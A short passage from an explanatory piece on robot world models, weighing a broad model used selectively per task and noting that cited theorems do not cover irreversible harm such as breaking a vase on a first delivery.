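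For a robot that will get new tasks, learning a broad model and using only the part each task needs seems better than either a small model alone or a policy that uses everything. The broad model takes more training than a small one, and the robot still needs a way to choose the right part for each task.

It also doesn't protect the vase during the first delivery. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't cover permanent damage, and neither does the theorem of Khetarpal and colleagues about what capable agents must model or Nayebi's result for agents that see the whole state. Learning afterwards that the vase mattered won't undo the damage, so before the robot sets off, it needs the vase in the part of the model it plans with and a reason not to break it.
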